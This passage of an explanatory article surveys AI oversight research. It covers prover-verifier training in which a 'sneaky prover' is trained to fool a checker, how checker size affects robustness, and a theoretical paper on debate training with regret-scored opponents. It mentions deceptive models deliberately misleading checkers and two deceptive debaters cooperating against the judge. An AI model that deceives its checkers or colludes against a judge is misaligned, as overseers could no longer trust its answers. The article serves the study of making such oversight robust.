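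The sneaky prover's best attempts then became training examples for the next checker. Over successive rounds, new sneaky provers needed more training to find a weakness. Once a checker one hundredth the size of the prover had trained for more than one round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Training was unstable with a checker one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, and a checker as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a checker similar to itself.

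Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution also found the helpful prover's later solutions easier to judge. When the researchers trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and largely unintelligible, but it was more accurate than the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy in exchange for readable solutions a "legibility tax". They suggest that one model could find the answer and another could rewrite the reasoning for a reader.

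DeepSeek's later system also retrained its checker as the prover improved, but it had no prover trained to deceive the checker. Adding one would be a direct way to look for the blind spots that repeated readings miss. But training a sneaky prover requires reliable labels for which of its solutions are wrong. Known answers provide these labels for school problems, while research proofs would need experts to label them. DeepMind's method needs no labels, but it leaves the judge with the same weaknesses throughout training.

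### What debaters can learn from verdicts

In training, debaters have to learn how the judge will respond to their arguments, whereas most debate theory assumes they already know this for every argument. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study this learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026). In each round, a question arrives, one debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers the proposer gives over time.

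They show that simply trying to win can fail even when the judge's verdicts follow a good rule. Suppose the same question comes up every round and the proposer has two arguments available. The judge always rules for the truth after the first argument, but believes whatever the opponent says after the second. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only when it loses. It has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the opponent then agrees with it, the proposer wins every round and never changes its answer.

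An opponent that only minimizes its worst possible losses has no incentive to object, because the argument it faces could be unbeatable in every round. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring the opponent on its regret, which counts only the rounds it could have won. The opponent then has an incentive to contradict the proposer, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Regret doesn't solve every case. In another of their examples, two opposing debaters give the wrong answer half the time in the worst case, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake. On most questions, the proposer has to guess which argument the judge will accept, so even a right answer can lose half the time. The best the proposer can guarantee is to lose no more than half of its rounds. It can do that while guessing at random on the one question whose answer it doesn't know, even though a single verdict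 would reveal the answer. Cooperating debaters aim to avoid wrong answers, so they learn from that verdict.

The result that matters most for DeepMind's experiment is that a judge that rarely errs can do much more harm in debate training than one would expect from its error rate. Suppose the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge. For some problems, k wrong verdicts then lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. When a learner sees the correct answers directly, k wrong labels eventually cause little more than k mistakes.

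These are worst cases with artificial judges, and the paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real training would go wrong. Cooperation is hard to recommend when the overseer suspects that a model is deceptive, since two such models could cooperate against the judge. The regret score is easier to adopt in principle, because it would remove the critic's penalty for failing to defeat a right answer. But a developer would need to know which solutions no honest critic could refute, which is usually what the debate is meant to find out.
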